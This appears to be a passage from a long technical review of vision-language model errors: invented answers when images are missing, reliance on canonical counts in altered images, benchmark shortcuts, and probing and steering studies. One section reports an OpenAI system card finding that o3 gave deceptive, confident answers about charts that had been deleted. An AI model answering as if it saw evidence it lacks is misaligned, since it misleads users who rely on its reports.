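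Gemini 3 Pro answered ninety-eight when asked to estimate the number of people in "this crowd". The question presupposes a crowd, so a large number is a more natural answer than zero for a model that accepts this premise. Asking "How many people are there?" would suggest less about the answer.

The researchers told GPT-5 to flag any reply that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted all the others as "mirages". A one-word guess therefore counted as much as an invented radiology report, so the 60% figure is a better measure of how often models failed to object than of how much they invented.

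The models answered as though they had an image more often when Asadi and colleagues told them to base their statements "on the visual evidence in the data". Most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time. Instructions like this are standard in tests with images, where they tend to raise accuracy, but they also imply that there is some visual evidence. The models pointed out the missing image more often in their public chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that developers use, but adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one made answers that assumed an image common again. These results fit the idea that the models infer from the text that an image exists.

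The researchers then ran four models on six established tests, with and without the images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average without them. The paper gives enough detail to compare the two conditions for three of the tests. MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with four answer options each, according to the paper. Questions in MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy) have up to five.

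| Test | Random guessing | GPT-5.1, without / with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without / with | Gemini 3 Pro, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | about 20% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MicroVQA | about 20% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |

All nine scores without images are well above random guessing, so the text helps. But the 70% to 80% figure overstates how much, because random guessing alone would earn a good part of the score on a multiple-choice test. Without images, GPT-5.1 keeps about 45% of its advantage over random guessing on MMMU-Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro keeps about 35%.

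In Asadi and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro gained 39.9 points from the images on MedXpertQA-MM and 36.7 on MicroVQA, in both cases more than it scored without them. This contradicts their statement that accuracy without the images was larger in every case than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score with images on all three tests and the worst without, so a stronger model is not necessarily better at guessing from the text.

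The text of a question can legitimately suggest its answer. A medical question may give the patient's age and symptoms, from which a doctor could often name the likely diagnosis. Other patterns in the text are accidents of how the questions were written. To show how much these patterns can help, researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it was trained on questions from the same collection, this result is a much stronger criticism of the test than of the models it beat.

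Telling a model that the image is missing changes its behaviour. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. They infer that the model has two ways of working and uses hidden patterns only when it behaves as if an image were there. That is possible, but the added instruction also asked for written reasons, and a warning may make a model more cautious. Either way, test designers who invite the model to guess can underestimate how much the question gives away.

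### OpenAI's test with deleted images

OpenAI has published a similar test of several of its own models, using questions about charts in scientific papers from the CharXiv dataset, with all the charts removed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 87% of responses from o3, a reasoning model released earlier that year, were deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. On its launch page, OpenAI described the same results as confident answers about images that did not exist.

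The improvement is large, but the test resembled the training. In training, OpenAI had given GPT-5 requests with important content removed, such as a question about an unavailable image, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. The result shows that training can teach a model to say when an image is missing, but not whether the model also becomes less inclined to guess when an image is present.

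Nor did the improvement last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, gives the rate at which the next two models attempted an answer:

| Model (thinking mode) | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's high rate to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which do not allow the model to say that the image is missing. The comparison supports this for GPT-5.2, whose rate fell by 35 points under the lenient format. But the format made no difference to GPT-5.1, so a strict instruction does not force a model to invent an answer. Even under the lenient format, GPT-5.2 had a higher rate than GPT-5.1. The rise from 9% to 34% may partly reflect a change of measure, since the August figures count responses classified as deceptive and the December figures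 count any attempt at an answer.

Requiring the model to answer with only an integer is realistic for counting, since a program that enters head counts in a spreadsheet will ask for exactly that. If the photo shows an empty beach, the model can correctly answer "0", but if the image failed to upload, any integer it gives is made up, including "0".

### False descriptions and common knowledge

Text can also mislead a model with a false description rather than a presupposition. Someone might write "The surfers are resting between waves" before asking about the empty beach, and the model may accept that people are present because captions are usually accurate. Common knowledge can cause errors even when the text isn't misleading. If a photograph shows a hand with six fingers, a model may still answer "five" to a neutral question about how many there are.

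*PhD* ("ChatGPT Prompted visual hallucination evaluation Dataset", 2024) is designed to separate these influences. Its basic version asks questions about 14,648 everyday images. Two other versions ask the same questions after a text written by ChatGPT, which is inaccurate in one version and incorrect in the other. The images and questions stay the same, so if a model answers correctly in the basic version but wrongly after the added text, the text probably misled it. The last version has no added text and uses 750 generated images that contradict common sense. Because these images are different, a low score could also mean that they are harder to interpret.

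VLind-Bench (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem by testing simpler abilities first. A wrong answer about a counterfactual image counts as evidence of a language prior only if the model has already passed tests of whether it can recall the relevant fact about the normal world, recognise what is in the picture, and set common knowledge aside when a text describes the unusual situation. If the model fails one of these tests, its wrong answer may have a different cause.

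Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *CDH-Bench* to measure what they call commonsense-driven hallucination (CDH), which is reporting what is normally true when the image visibly shows something else. They generated 300 pairs of images, each with an ordinary and an anomalous version of the same scene. The anomalies were divided equally among unusual numbers, relations and attributes. Eight models answered the same questions about both versions. On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 75.2% for the anomalous images, 16.4 points lower than for the ordinary ones. On questions with four options, one of them the common-sense answer, it was 66.9% for the anomalous images, 25.2 points lower.

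These are the multiple-choice results for the 100 pairs with unusual numbers. The last column shows how often the model chose the usual number when it answered incorrectly on an anomalous image.

| Model | Ordinary images correct | Anomalous images correct | Errors that gave the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 79.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 95.9% | 74.7% | 66.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 88.0% | 71.0% | 65.5% |
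| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 69.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0% | 65.0% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0% | 48.0% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.0% | 47.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 91.0% | 43.0% | 66.7% |

A model that erred at random would pick the usual number a third of the time, since it is one of three wrong options. Kimi K2.5 picked it in 79% of its errors, which is strong evidence that common knowledge affected its answers. GPT-5.4 was wrong about 52 of the anomalous images. It gave the usual number for 28 of them and, for the other 24, a number that matched neither the picture nor common knowledge. It made only 10 errors on all the ordinary images, so some of the anomalous images were probably harder to count or to relate to the options.

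The wording of the questions also provides cues. In the published yes-or-no examples, such as "Does the mouth have 2 rows of teeth and not 3 rows?", the right answer is "yes" for the ordinary image and "no" for the anomalous one. A model that tends to answer "yes" would therefore seem to depend on common sense, and one that tends to answer "no" would seem to resist it. Chen and colleagues suggest something like this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did slightly better on the anomalous images in this format. Some multiple-choice questions ask what is unusual about the picture, which implies an anomaly and so points the model towards the right answer on the images meant to be difficult.

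### Filling a gap and overriding what is visible

The no-image results may not explain errors about real photographs. A model without an image has no visual evidence against its guess, and it might drop that guess when given a photograph. The black images in the SpurLens tests gave the model evidence that nothing was visible, whereas Phantom-0 and OpenAI's test with deleted charts gave it no visual evidence. Both measure how readily a model answers when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they do not claim that models never use images.

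Goyal and colleagues' pairs, the false texts in *PhD*, VLind-Bench and CDH-Bench all give the model an image, so they are better evidence about overriding. It is hard to conclude more from the answers alone because, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out, reliance on text cannot be observed directly in an answer given with an image. The paper instead compares that answer with the one given without the image, which is an imperfect substitute. If a photograph shows two people on a beach, a model may answer "two" without it because that is a common number, and "two" with it because it has counted them.

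In the Stanford study, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without images, then scored the same models on the rest with the images restored. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below random guessing. Its accuracy on the removed questions, with images, works out at about 75%, so nearly all of its correct answers were to questions that at least one model could answer from the text. The gap was much smaller on MMMU-Pro, about 79% on the removed questions and 67% on the rest, and there the images must have contributed a great deal. Badly written or very difficult questions would also be more likely to survive the removal, so the steep fall on MicroVQA does not prove that GPT-5.1 ignored the images, but it does make it hard to argue that guessing stops whenever an image is available.

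The empty beach differs from both cases. The model has a photograph, unlike in Phantom-0, but the evidence against "two" is that the photograph shows no people, whereas a sixth finger is visible. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish between inventing what is absent and overriding what is present. A direct test of the wording's effect would keep the photograph fixed and change only the question. If a model answers "two" to "How many people are sitting?" and "no" to "Is anyone there?", the surfboards cannot account for the difference, because they are in the picture both times.

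## Wrong counts of absent objects and of familiar parts

A model asked how many people are on an empty beach should answer "zero", which is a rare answer to a "how many" question. One small test of this came from research on counting very large numbers of objects.

### When the right answer is zero

VLMs' counting errors grow quickly in crowded images. *LVLM-Count* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Ghofrani and Fountoulakis, 2024) addresses this by cutting an image into pieces and adding up the counts. Given the question "How many brown eggs are in the image?", a language model extracts the phrase "brown eggs". GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, locates the area with the eggs, and the program crops the image to that area. GroundingDINO and SAM, a model that traces the outlines of objects, then mark each egg. The program sorts the eggs into groups from left to right and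 draws a dividing line between neighbouring groups. A path-finding algorithm steers the line around the eggs, because the VLM might count a cut egg twice. The VLM then counts the eggs in each piece. On a collection with 7 to 3,731 objects per image, this method reduced GPT-4o's average error from 25.6 objects to 17.9.

The sum is only right if the VLM answers "zero" for a piece with no eggs in it. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues tested whether VLMs do this, using 102 questions about photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public collection with 20 kinds of object. About ten of the photographs produced at least one piece without the object being counted. The VLMs counted the objects in these pieces twice, once with the plain question and once with "Say 0 if you do not see any." added.

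| Model | Non-zero answers, plain question | Non-zero answers, added sentence | Average count, plain question | Average count, added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 18% | 2.24 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 42% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Dividing the average count by the share of non-zero answers gives the average size of a false count. With the plain question, this is 2.0 for GPT-4o, about 5 for Gemma 3 and 1.2 for Qwen2-VL. GPT-4o's average matches "2", the most common number in the early sets of questions about photographs, but it could come from a mix of ones and larger numbers. The three models clearly do not share a default number.

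GPT-4o's false counts fell from 39% to 15% when the wording changed but the pieces stayed the same, so the wording seems to cause more than half of its errors here. The rest must have another cause, such as a shape that resembles the object.

These rates are rough because they come from only about ten photographs. In about half, the object was missing from the whole photograph, as people are from the empty beach, and in the others it was missing only from one piece of the photograph.

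Using crops could bias the rate of false counts in either direction. The method accepts very weak matches from the detector, so a crop from a photograph without the object may show whatever looked most like it, which would raise the rate. But a crop also removes much of the scene, including cues such as surfboards, which would lower it. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues report the effect of the added sentence only for empty pieces. The sentence might also make a model miss real objects, as asking for a description first did in the tests by Hosseini and colleagues.

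The results also combine different kinds of object, so they don't include a separate rate for people. A direct test would be to show models whole photographs of beaches and playgrounds, some without people, and ask how many people are in each, with and without the added sentence.

### Familiar things with an extra part

The canonical count is the usual number of a familiar thing's parts, such as four legs for a dog. CDH-Bench showed that models often give this number even for counterfactual images, which are altered to show a different number.

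Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested this with 1,392 images. They added a leg to 91 animals, so that birds had three and mammals had five. They also added a stripe to the Adidas logo and changed flags by one star or stripe, chess sets by one piece, and game boards by one row or column. Two other tasks used optical illusions and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

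The main test used five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about 66 unedited images, but their average accuracy on the main test was 17.05%.

| Task | Correct answers | Answers that matched the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Parts of logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
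| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The illusions raise the average because they are yes-or-no questions, and guessing gets about half of them right. Without them, the average is 11.4%. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 30.7% across all seven tasks. It answered 85% of the chess questions correctly but fewer than 5% of those about animal legs.

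The perfect scores on unedited images do not prove that the models can count these parts, since a model could give the same answers from memory. It might know that a Go board has 19 lines in each direction but be unable to count them in any picture. The last column of the table is better evidence. It shows the share of answers that match the canonical count, a measure Vo and colleagues call the bias rate. A model that had only miscounted a dog's five legs would sometimes answer "six" or "three", but 94% of the answers about legs were the canonical count.

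The legs are also easy enough to see. People who saw the edited animals for two seconds counted the legs correctly 94% of the time. With only a fifth of a second, they were right half the time and often gave the canonical count themselves. Three open models that can point to objects as they count them averaged 56% on the legs. The smallest, Moondream-2B, scored 74%.

In the patterned grids, the number of circles or marks per cell grows towards the centre, except in one cell. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so no model could have memorised them, yet 43.5% of the answers were the number that would fit the pattern in the surrounding cells. A model's expectation about a number can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

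### Removing what identifies the subject

Vo and colleagues then removed the background and asked the same questions. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The "background" they removed included much more than scenery. For example, they cropped the animal pictures to the legs, which removed most of the body.

The bias rate fell by 41 points, but the share of correct answers rose by only about 21. Wrong answers other than the canonical count made up the rest, rising from about 7% to 27%. Recognising the subject was thus a major cause of the wrong counts, but the models still did poorly on these tasks when they had less to recognise.

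The larger size of the legs in a crop probably explains little of the gain, because enlarging the whole image from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised accuracy by only 2.85 points.

### Longer reasoning, tools and hints

Three of the models that Vo and colleagues tested, o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, can write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy rose with the length of this reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to "overthinking". However, the models set the length themselves, and they may have reasoned longest about the hardest questions. The group of longest answers also contained only 57 for Grok-4, 13 for o4-mini and one for o3. A better test would vary the permitted reasoning length for the same question.

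The bias rate kept falling as the reasoning got longer, even where accuracy also fell. Longer reasoning seems to make models less likely to give the canonical count, but not always more likely to give the right one. o3 wrote no reasoning for 36% of the questions.

Vo and colleagues also ran o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could use Python code to crop and enlarge the image. It did so for only 29.7% of the questions. On the same images, it scored 25.1% with access to these tools and 23.2% without. Its accuracy was 51.6% when it used them, but this figure may be high partly because of which questions it used them for. Failure to use the tools does not explain all of its errors, since it used them for 40% of the questions about animal legs and got only 8% of those right.

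Simple instructions helped little. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Vo and colleagues got mixed results with a much stronger hint. They showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini labelled pictures of a four-legged animal and a five-legged one, and warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy at counting legs rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but the model may partly have copied the example, since "five" was the right answer for 68 of the 91 animals.

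With the same help, o4-mini reached only 8.3% accuracy. Its bias rate dropped from 97% to 13%, so nearly four fifths of its answers were wrong in other ways. A warning can evidently make a model give the canonical count less often without making it count correctly.

### Smaller numbers and newer models

Large numbers make it hard to tell the influence of the canonical count from ordinary miscounting, so Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) kept most of the numbers small in *CounterCount*. They used an image generator to make 554 pairs of images, and people checked every pair. Each pair has an ordinary and a counterfactual version of the same picture, such as a parrot with two legs and the same parrot with four. The pairs cover 379 subjects, from insects to company logos.

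The 16 models included GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, both released in mid-2026. Their reasoning modes were switched off, and they answered multiple-choice questions whose four options always included the canonical count. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the counterfactual ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%, respectively.

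A high score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of the score on the counterfactual images, the other half of the test. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the counterfactual ones, where Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 64.6%.

On counterfactual images, 77% of the models' errors were the canonical count, whereas random errors would have matched it a third of the time. The share was still about 74% when the models had to supply the number themselves, without multiple-choice options that might have drawn attention to the canonical count by listing it.

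The comparison favors the humans in two ways. Each human score is the majority vote of 25 people, which removes individual mistakes. They had also passed a trial in which six of the ten images were counterfactual, so they had reason to expect strange pictures. Neither advantage could plausibly explain a 48-point gap, especially since an explicit warning raised the models' accuracy by only 4.3 points.

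The models counted correctly in 82% of the counterfactual images of buildings but in only 20% of those of insects and similar creatures. They gave the canonical count for 9% of the first group and 73% of the second. The strength of the expectation probably matters, since a cottage can have three chimneys, but an insect with eight legs conflicts with what the models saw in training.

But insect legs may also be harder to count than cottage chimneys, because there are more of them and they are thin. Across all counterfactual images, accuracy was 69% when the right answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. Some of these errors may be ordinary miscounts, even though the test was designed to avoid them.

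The two studies differ on whether larger models do better. In CounterCount, accuracy rose with size within every open model family except Gemma 3. Vo and colleagues found that larger models relied more on the canonical count. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave that count for 68% of the questions, compared with 53% for the 7-billion version. Vo and colleagues compared only two pairs of models, so their result is weak evidence for a general rule.

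### Missing parts and extra parts

Models miss removed parts more often than added ones. In CounterCount, they gave the canonical count for 64% to 67% of images with parts removed, but only 22% to 36% with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook, and that models then fill them in from prior knowledge. A model can detect an extra tail in the image, but only ordinary grass appears where a leg is missing.

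Another likely reason is that parts are often hidden in real photographs. Suppose that for every photograph of a three-legged dog there are 1,000 of four-legged dogs, 100 of them with one leg hidden (invented figures). A model that answers "four" whenever three legs are visible would then be right about 99% of the time. This doesn't apply to a fifth leg, because a normal dog never shows five. In CounterCount, the edited area was always fully visible, so the habit leads to errors there.

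Models can still miss extra parts. Every edited animal in the test by Vo and colleagues had one extra leg, and the models nearly always gave the usual number. Those models were older, and a fifth leg is less noticeable than a second or third tail.

Some of the CounterCount images have none of the parts to be counted, such as a picture of the cartoon character Pikachu without its red cheeks. Accuracy was low when the right answer was zero or one, although these are the smallest numbers in the test. The images with nothing to count resemble the empty beach, because both show a subject strongly associated with what is missing. The association should be weaker for the beach, though, since empty beaches are common and Pikachu almost always has two red cheeks.

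### Blurring, warnings, reasoning and attention

Alzahrani and colleagues tried four ways to reduce the models' reliance on the canonical count. These are the average changes on the counterfactual images, in percentage points:

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
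| Switch on reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

All four helped, but the gap between ordinary and counterfactual images was 42 points. Blurring had a much smaller effect than removing the background did in the other study. One reason may be that blurring left more for the models to recognise, since a sharp leg or feather on a blurred shape still suggests a bird. The reasoning result comes from a single run of four open models, so it may not apply to the strongest reasoning models.

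Before a language model produces a word, it combines information from the earlier tokens, including the visual ones. It gives each token a weight, called attention, that determines how much the token contributes. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention to the visual tokens covering the counted parts. It was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. This comparison can't show that low attention caused the errors, because parts that stand out may both attract more attention and be easier to count.

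To test for a cause, the researchers increased the attention directly. In selected heads, they multiplied the weights of the relevant tokens by a factor α of 2 or 3 and rescaled all the weights so that they again added up to 1. If the counted parts had a share w of a head's attention, their new share is

w′ = αw / (1 + (α − 1)w).

With α = 3, for example, a share of 2% becomes about 5.8%. In some versions, the selected heads also did not attend to the rest of the image.

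Accuracy rose in all 14 open models, with gains ranging from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B (five more correct answers out of 554) to 5.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. These are optimistic estimates because they use the best of 12 settings for each model, and Alzahrani and colleagues describe them as an upper bound.

They also argue that the method adds no information, so the models must already have had some of the evidence they needed. That is true of the pixels, but the method depends on boxes that people drew around the counted parts. These boxes supply the parts' locations, which a model would otherwise have to find.

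A model can also miscount objects that it attends to strongly. In an example from Vo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo but still answered "four". Attention shows where a model draws information from, but testing whether it internally represents the right number requires other methods, such as training a small classifier on its vectors.

### Whether the subject's name matters

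The two studies appear to disagree about the effect of naming the subject. Vo and colleagues wrote the name above each image, such as "Adidas" above the shoe with four stripes, and average accuracy fell by 4.49 points. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", and the results barely changed.

The difference between text in an image and text in a question can't resolve this, because Vo and colleagues also named the subject in the question. When they changed "this puzzle" to "this Sudoku puzzle" and made similar changes in the other tasks, the average accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini fell by 4.75 points.

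More than half of that fall came from the chess pieces, where o4-mini's accuracy dropped from 44.1% to 15.6%. Accuracy on animal legs, the task most like CounterCount, stayed at 0.1%, but it could hardly have fallen further.

The word "parrot" may add nothing because a photograph of a parrot is already easy to recognise. With a diagram of a chessboard, a model might sometimes count the pieces if the question doesn't mention chess, but answer 32 if it does. Reasoning may also play a part. Including the name in the question lowered the score of o4-mini, a reasoning model, by 7.1 points and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 2.4, and Alzahrani and colleagues had reasoning switched off. Neither study tested these explanations.

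The general words in CounterCount also left many clues in the questions. "Flag", "logo" and "human" still narrow down the subject, and the questions still included the name of the part to be counted. A question such as "How many trunks does this animal have?" makes it easy to guess that the animal is an elephant.

The result from Alzahrani and colleagues supports the claim that recognising the subject in the image is enough to prompt the canonical count. They go further and conclude that the knowledge behind the errors must come from the visual side of the model, but the fact that parrots have two legs could still be stored in the language model. Neither experiment tells us much about the empty beach, because the question "How many people are there?" names the missing object. Adding the sentence "Say 0 if you do not see any" is a more relevant change of wording, and it had a large effect.

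### Current scores on ordinary counting

The low scores on counterfactual images do not mean that today's models can't count. The *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026) from Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software, covers practical scenes. Its questions include how many workers are on a steel grid in a construction pit (eight) and how many capsules are left in a blister pack (22), which a model can't answer from general knowledge.

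In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% with high reasoning effort, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3% with low effort. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 90.1% with high effort and 88.3% with low effort. For comparison, GPT-4o gave the exact number for 30% of the PASCAL VOC questions that Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues used, but those questions included a larger share of high counts than ordinary photographs would.

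Roboflow doesn't give the number of images, but the scores of individual runs differ by multiples of about 1.35 points, which would fit a set of 74 images. If so, the top two scores differ by less than one image per run, and their order means little.

These scores can't be compared directly with those on the counterfactual images, because both the pictures and the models differ. Neither Vo and colleagues nor Alzahrani and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2, which may count the legs of a five-legged dog much more accurately than the models they tested. A high score on ordinary counting would not show that they do, since Sonnet 5 did very well on the ordinary half of CounterCount but very badly on the other half.

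The sample questions that Roboflow publishes all have answers of four or more, so a model that never answered "zero" could get every one right. Correct answers to these questions therefore wouldn't show that a model answers "zero" for an empty beach.

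## Where the error arises inside the model and whether it can be detected there

When a model reports two people on an empty beach, the error could arise in the vision encoder, in the language model, or in the last step, which turns a vector into a word. The location matters for repair, since a better encoder can't help if the encoder was already right. It also matters for detection, because a monitoring program might be able to find the correct fact if it is still somewhere inside the model.

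### Three accounts of the error

On one account, the error arises in the encoder. The visual tokens for the empty beach would be too similar to those for a beach with two surfers for the rest of the model to distinguish the scenes. If this is right, a sharper image or a better encoder should help, while retraining the language model could only change how it guesses.

Another possible explanation is that the encoder represents the difference but the language model does not use it. The visual tokens would then differ between the two beaches, but painting the surfers out of the photograph would not change the answer.

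The language model may also process the image correctly but convert the result into the wrong word. If so, the right count should be recoverable from the vector just before the output, and retraining only the last step should correct many of the counts. The model should also do better on questions that involve quantity without naming a number, such as whether two groups are the same size.

These accounts can all be true of different errors, and a single answer can suffer from more than one fault.

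### Probes and steering

Researchers use a linear probe to test whether a model's internal vectors contain a given piece of information, such as whether an image shows people. They run the model, without changing it, on labelled images and save an internal vector h for each. They then fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is positive for images with people and negative for images without. If the probe also works on new images, the vectors contain the information in an easily accessible form.

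Even if a probe can read information from the model's activations, that does not mean the model uses it. The probe may also have learned a spurious cue, as the encoder classifiers in the SpurLens tests could have done. To check for this, a probe for people would need to be tested on images of beaches with surfboards, some with people and some without.

A steering intervention tests whether a direction in the model's internal vectors influences its answer. While the model processes an image, the researcher changes an internal vector h to h + αd, where d is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. If adding the probe's direction for "three" makes the model answer "three" more often, and adding random directions of the same size does not, then the probe's direction affects the answer, but this does not show that it was involved in the original mistake.

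### Answers that stay the same when the image changes

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested whether models ignore information that their encoders represent. A detector located the part of the image that the question was about, and a program blurred it. With P(w) for the probability of the next word w before the blurring and P′(w) for its probability afterwards, the Visual Sensitivity Index is

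VSI = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / P′(w)), summed over all words.

The index is zero if the blurring changes nothing. Across six open models and three tests, including POPE, it was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of the questions. The models did generally use the images, since only 6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers scored below 0.05 when the whole image was blurred.

Zhang then used 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had hardly reacted to the blurring to train a probe on each model's encoder to distinguish the blurred images from the originals. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely next word changed for only 2% to 11% of the questions. Zhang subtracted the second percentage from the first and got a gap of 66 to 71 points between encoder and language model. This overstates the result because a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time, so an encoder with no trace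 of the blurring would still produce a gap of about 50 points if the answers never changed.

The experiment blurred the image directly, so it does show that the blurred region had little influence on these answers. The probes show only that the encoder registered the blur, not that it represented the fact in question. An unchanged answer may also be correct. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate was 10.5% for the fifth of questions with the lowest index and zero for the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, a test of basic visual distinctions, the order reversed, with error rates of 15% for the lowest fifth and 25% for the highest.

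The method also works poorly for the photograph of the empty beach. If the detector finds no people, the program blurs the whole photograph, because no single part of it contains the evidence that nobody is there.

### The right count behind a wrong answer

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, looked for correct counts inside four open models, two from the InternVL2 family and two from Qwen3-VL. They generated four sets of 1,170 images, each image showing one to nine coloured shapes on a white background, and also used photographs from CountBench, an existing counting test. From the vector at the end of the question, they trained some probes to predict the true count and others to predict the model's own answer.

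The probes for the true count scored above 80% (F1), except the simplest one, which had to express the count as a single number on a scale. InternVL2-1B itself answered correctly for only 24% to 30% of the generated images, so the probes must often have been right when the model was wrong. Probes could also read the true count from earlier layers than they could read the model's answer.

However, all the shapes were about the same size, so the total coloured area nearly determined how many there were. A probe with hundreds of training images could learn to convert area into a count even if the model had never counted anything.

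El-Shangiti and colleagues also compared the directions that the two kinds of probe used. The directions were almost unrelated for probes that can represent curved patterns, and they take this as a sign that the true count and the answer are "misaligned" inside the model. But they do not report comparing two such probes trained separately on the same labels, which might also use different directions.

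Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. With w_true for the probe's weights for the true count and w_answer for its weights for the model's answer, they added the direction

d = (w_true − w_answer) / ‖w_true − w_answer‖

to the vector in one layer of InternVL2-1B. On images with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. On two of the other sets it rose by 6 to 8 points. Random directions never helped, and at high strength even the probe's direction did harm.

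This shows that the direction causally affects the answer in one small model. Because the researchers used the true count to choose the direction, the result does not show that the model had counted correctly. Pushing the model towards a wrong number might have changed the answer just as easily, but they did not report trying this.

### Retraining only the last step

The output layer of a language model has a weight vector u for each word. It scores each word by the dot product u·h, where h is the final vector, and the word with the highest score is the most likely. If h encodes the correct count of seven but the weights for "seven" align poorly with it, the model may produce "six".

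Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, found evidence of this in generated images with one to nine simple shapes. Linear probes on the final vector were almost always right, while LLaVA-OneVision's own answers were about 30 points less accurate. The researchers then retrained only the output layer. For the generated images, they trained on different shapes and colours from those in the test.

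| Model | Generated images, before | Generated images, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7% | 66.6% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% | 81.1% | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9% | 89.3% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7% | 80.1% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

The gain of up to 21 points on generated images is good evidence that the final vectors contained information about quantity that the original output layer did not use well. It is weaker evidence that the output layer caused the errors, because retraining that layer can also compensate for an earlier fault. Alghisi and colleagues noticed that unusually good results for images with nine objects persisted after the retraining, and they concluded that such biases lie deeper in the model.

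On photographs, the average gain was only 4.5 points. Objects in photographs overlap and vary in appearance, so more of the errors probably arise before the last step. Some training photographs had none of the objects being counted, but all the test photographs had at least two, so the experiment did not test whether the retrained models answer "zero" more reliably.

### Adding up what the encoder has found

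In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ruled out the coloured-area shortcut by adding white stones to images of Go boards and asking only for the number of black ones. They trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones in images. It counted perfectly within these ranges, but its accuracy was 0% from 50 stones on, even though it could count that many characters in text.

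They considered three possible faults, namely failing to pick out the stones, losing the sense of quantity, and failing to attach the right number word. To test for the first, they trained a probe f to decide whether each visual token z contained a black stone (1) or not (0), and added up the decisions:

N = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

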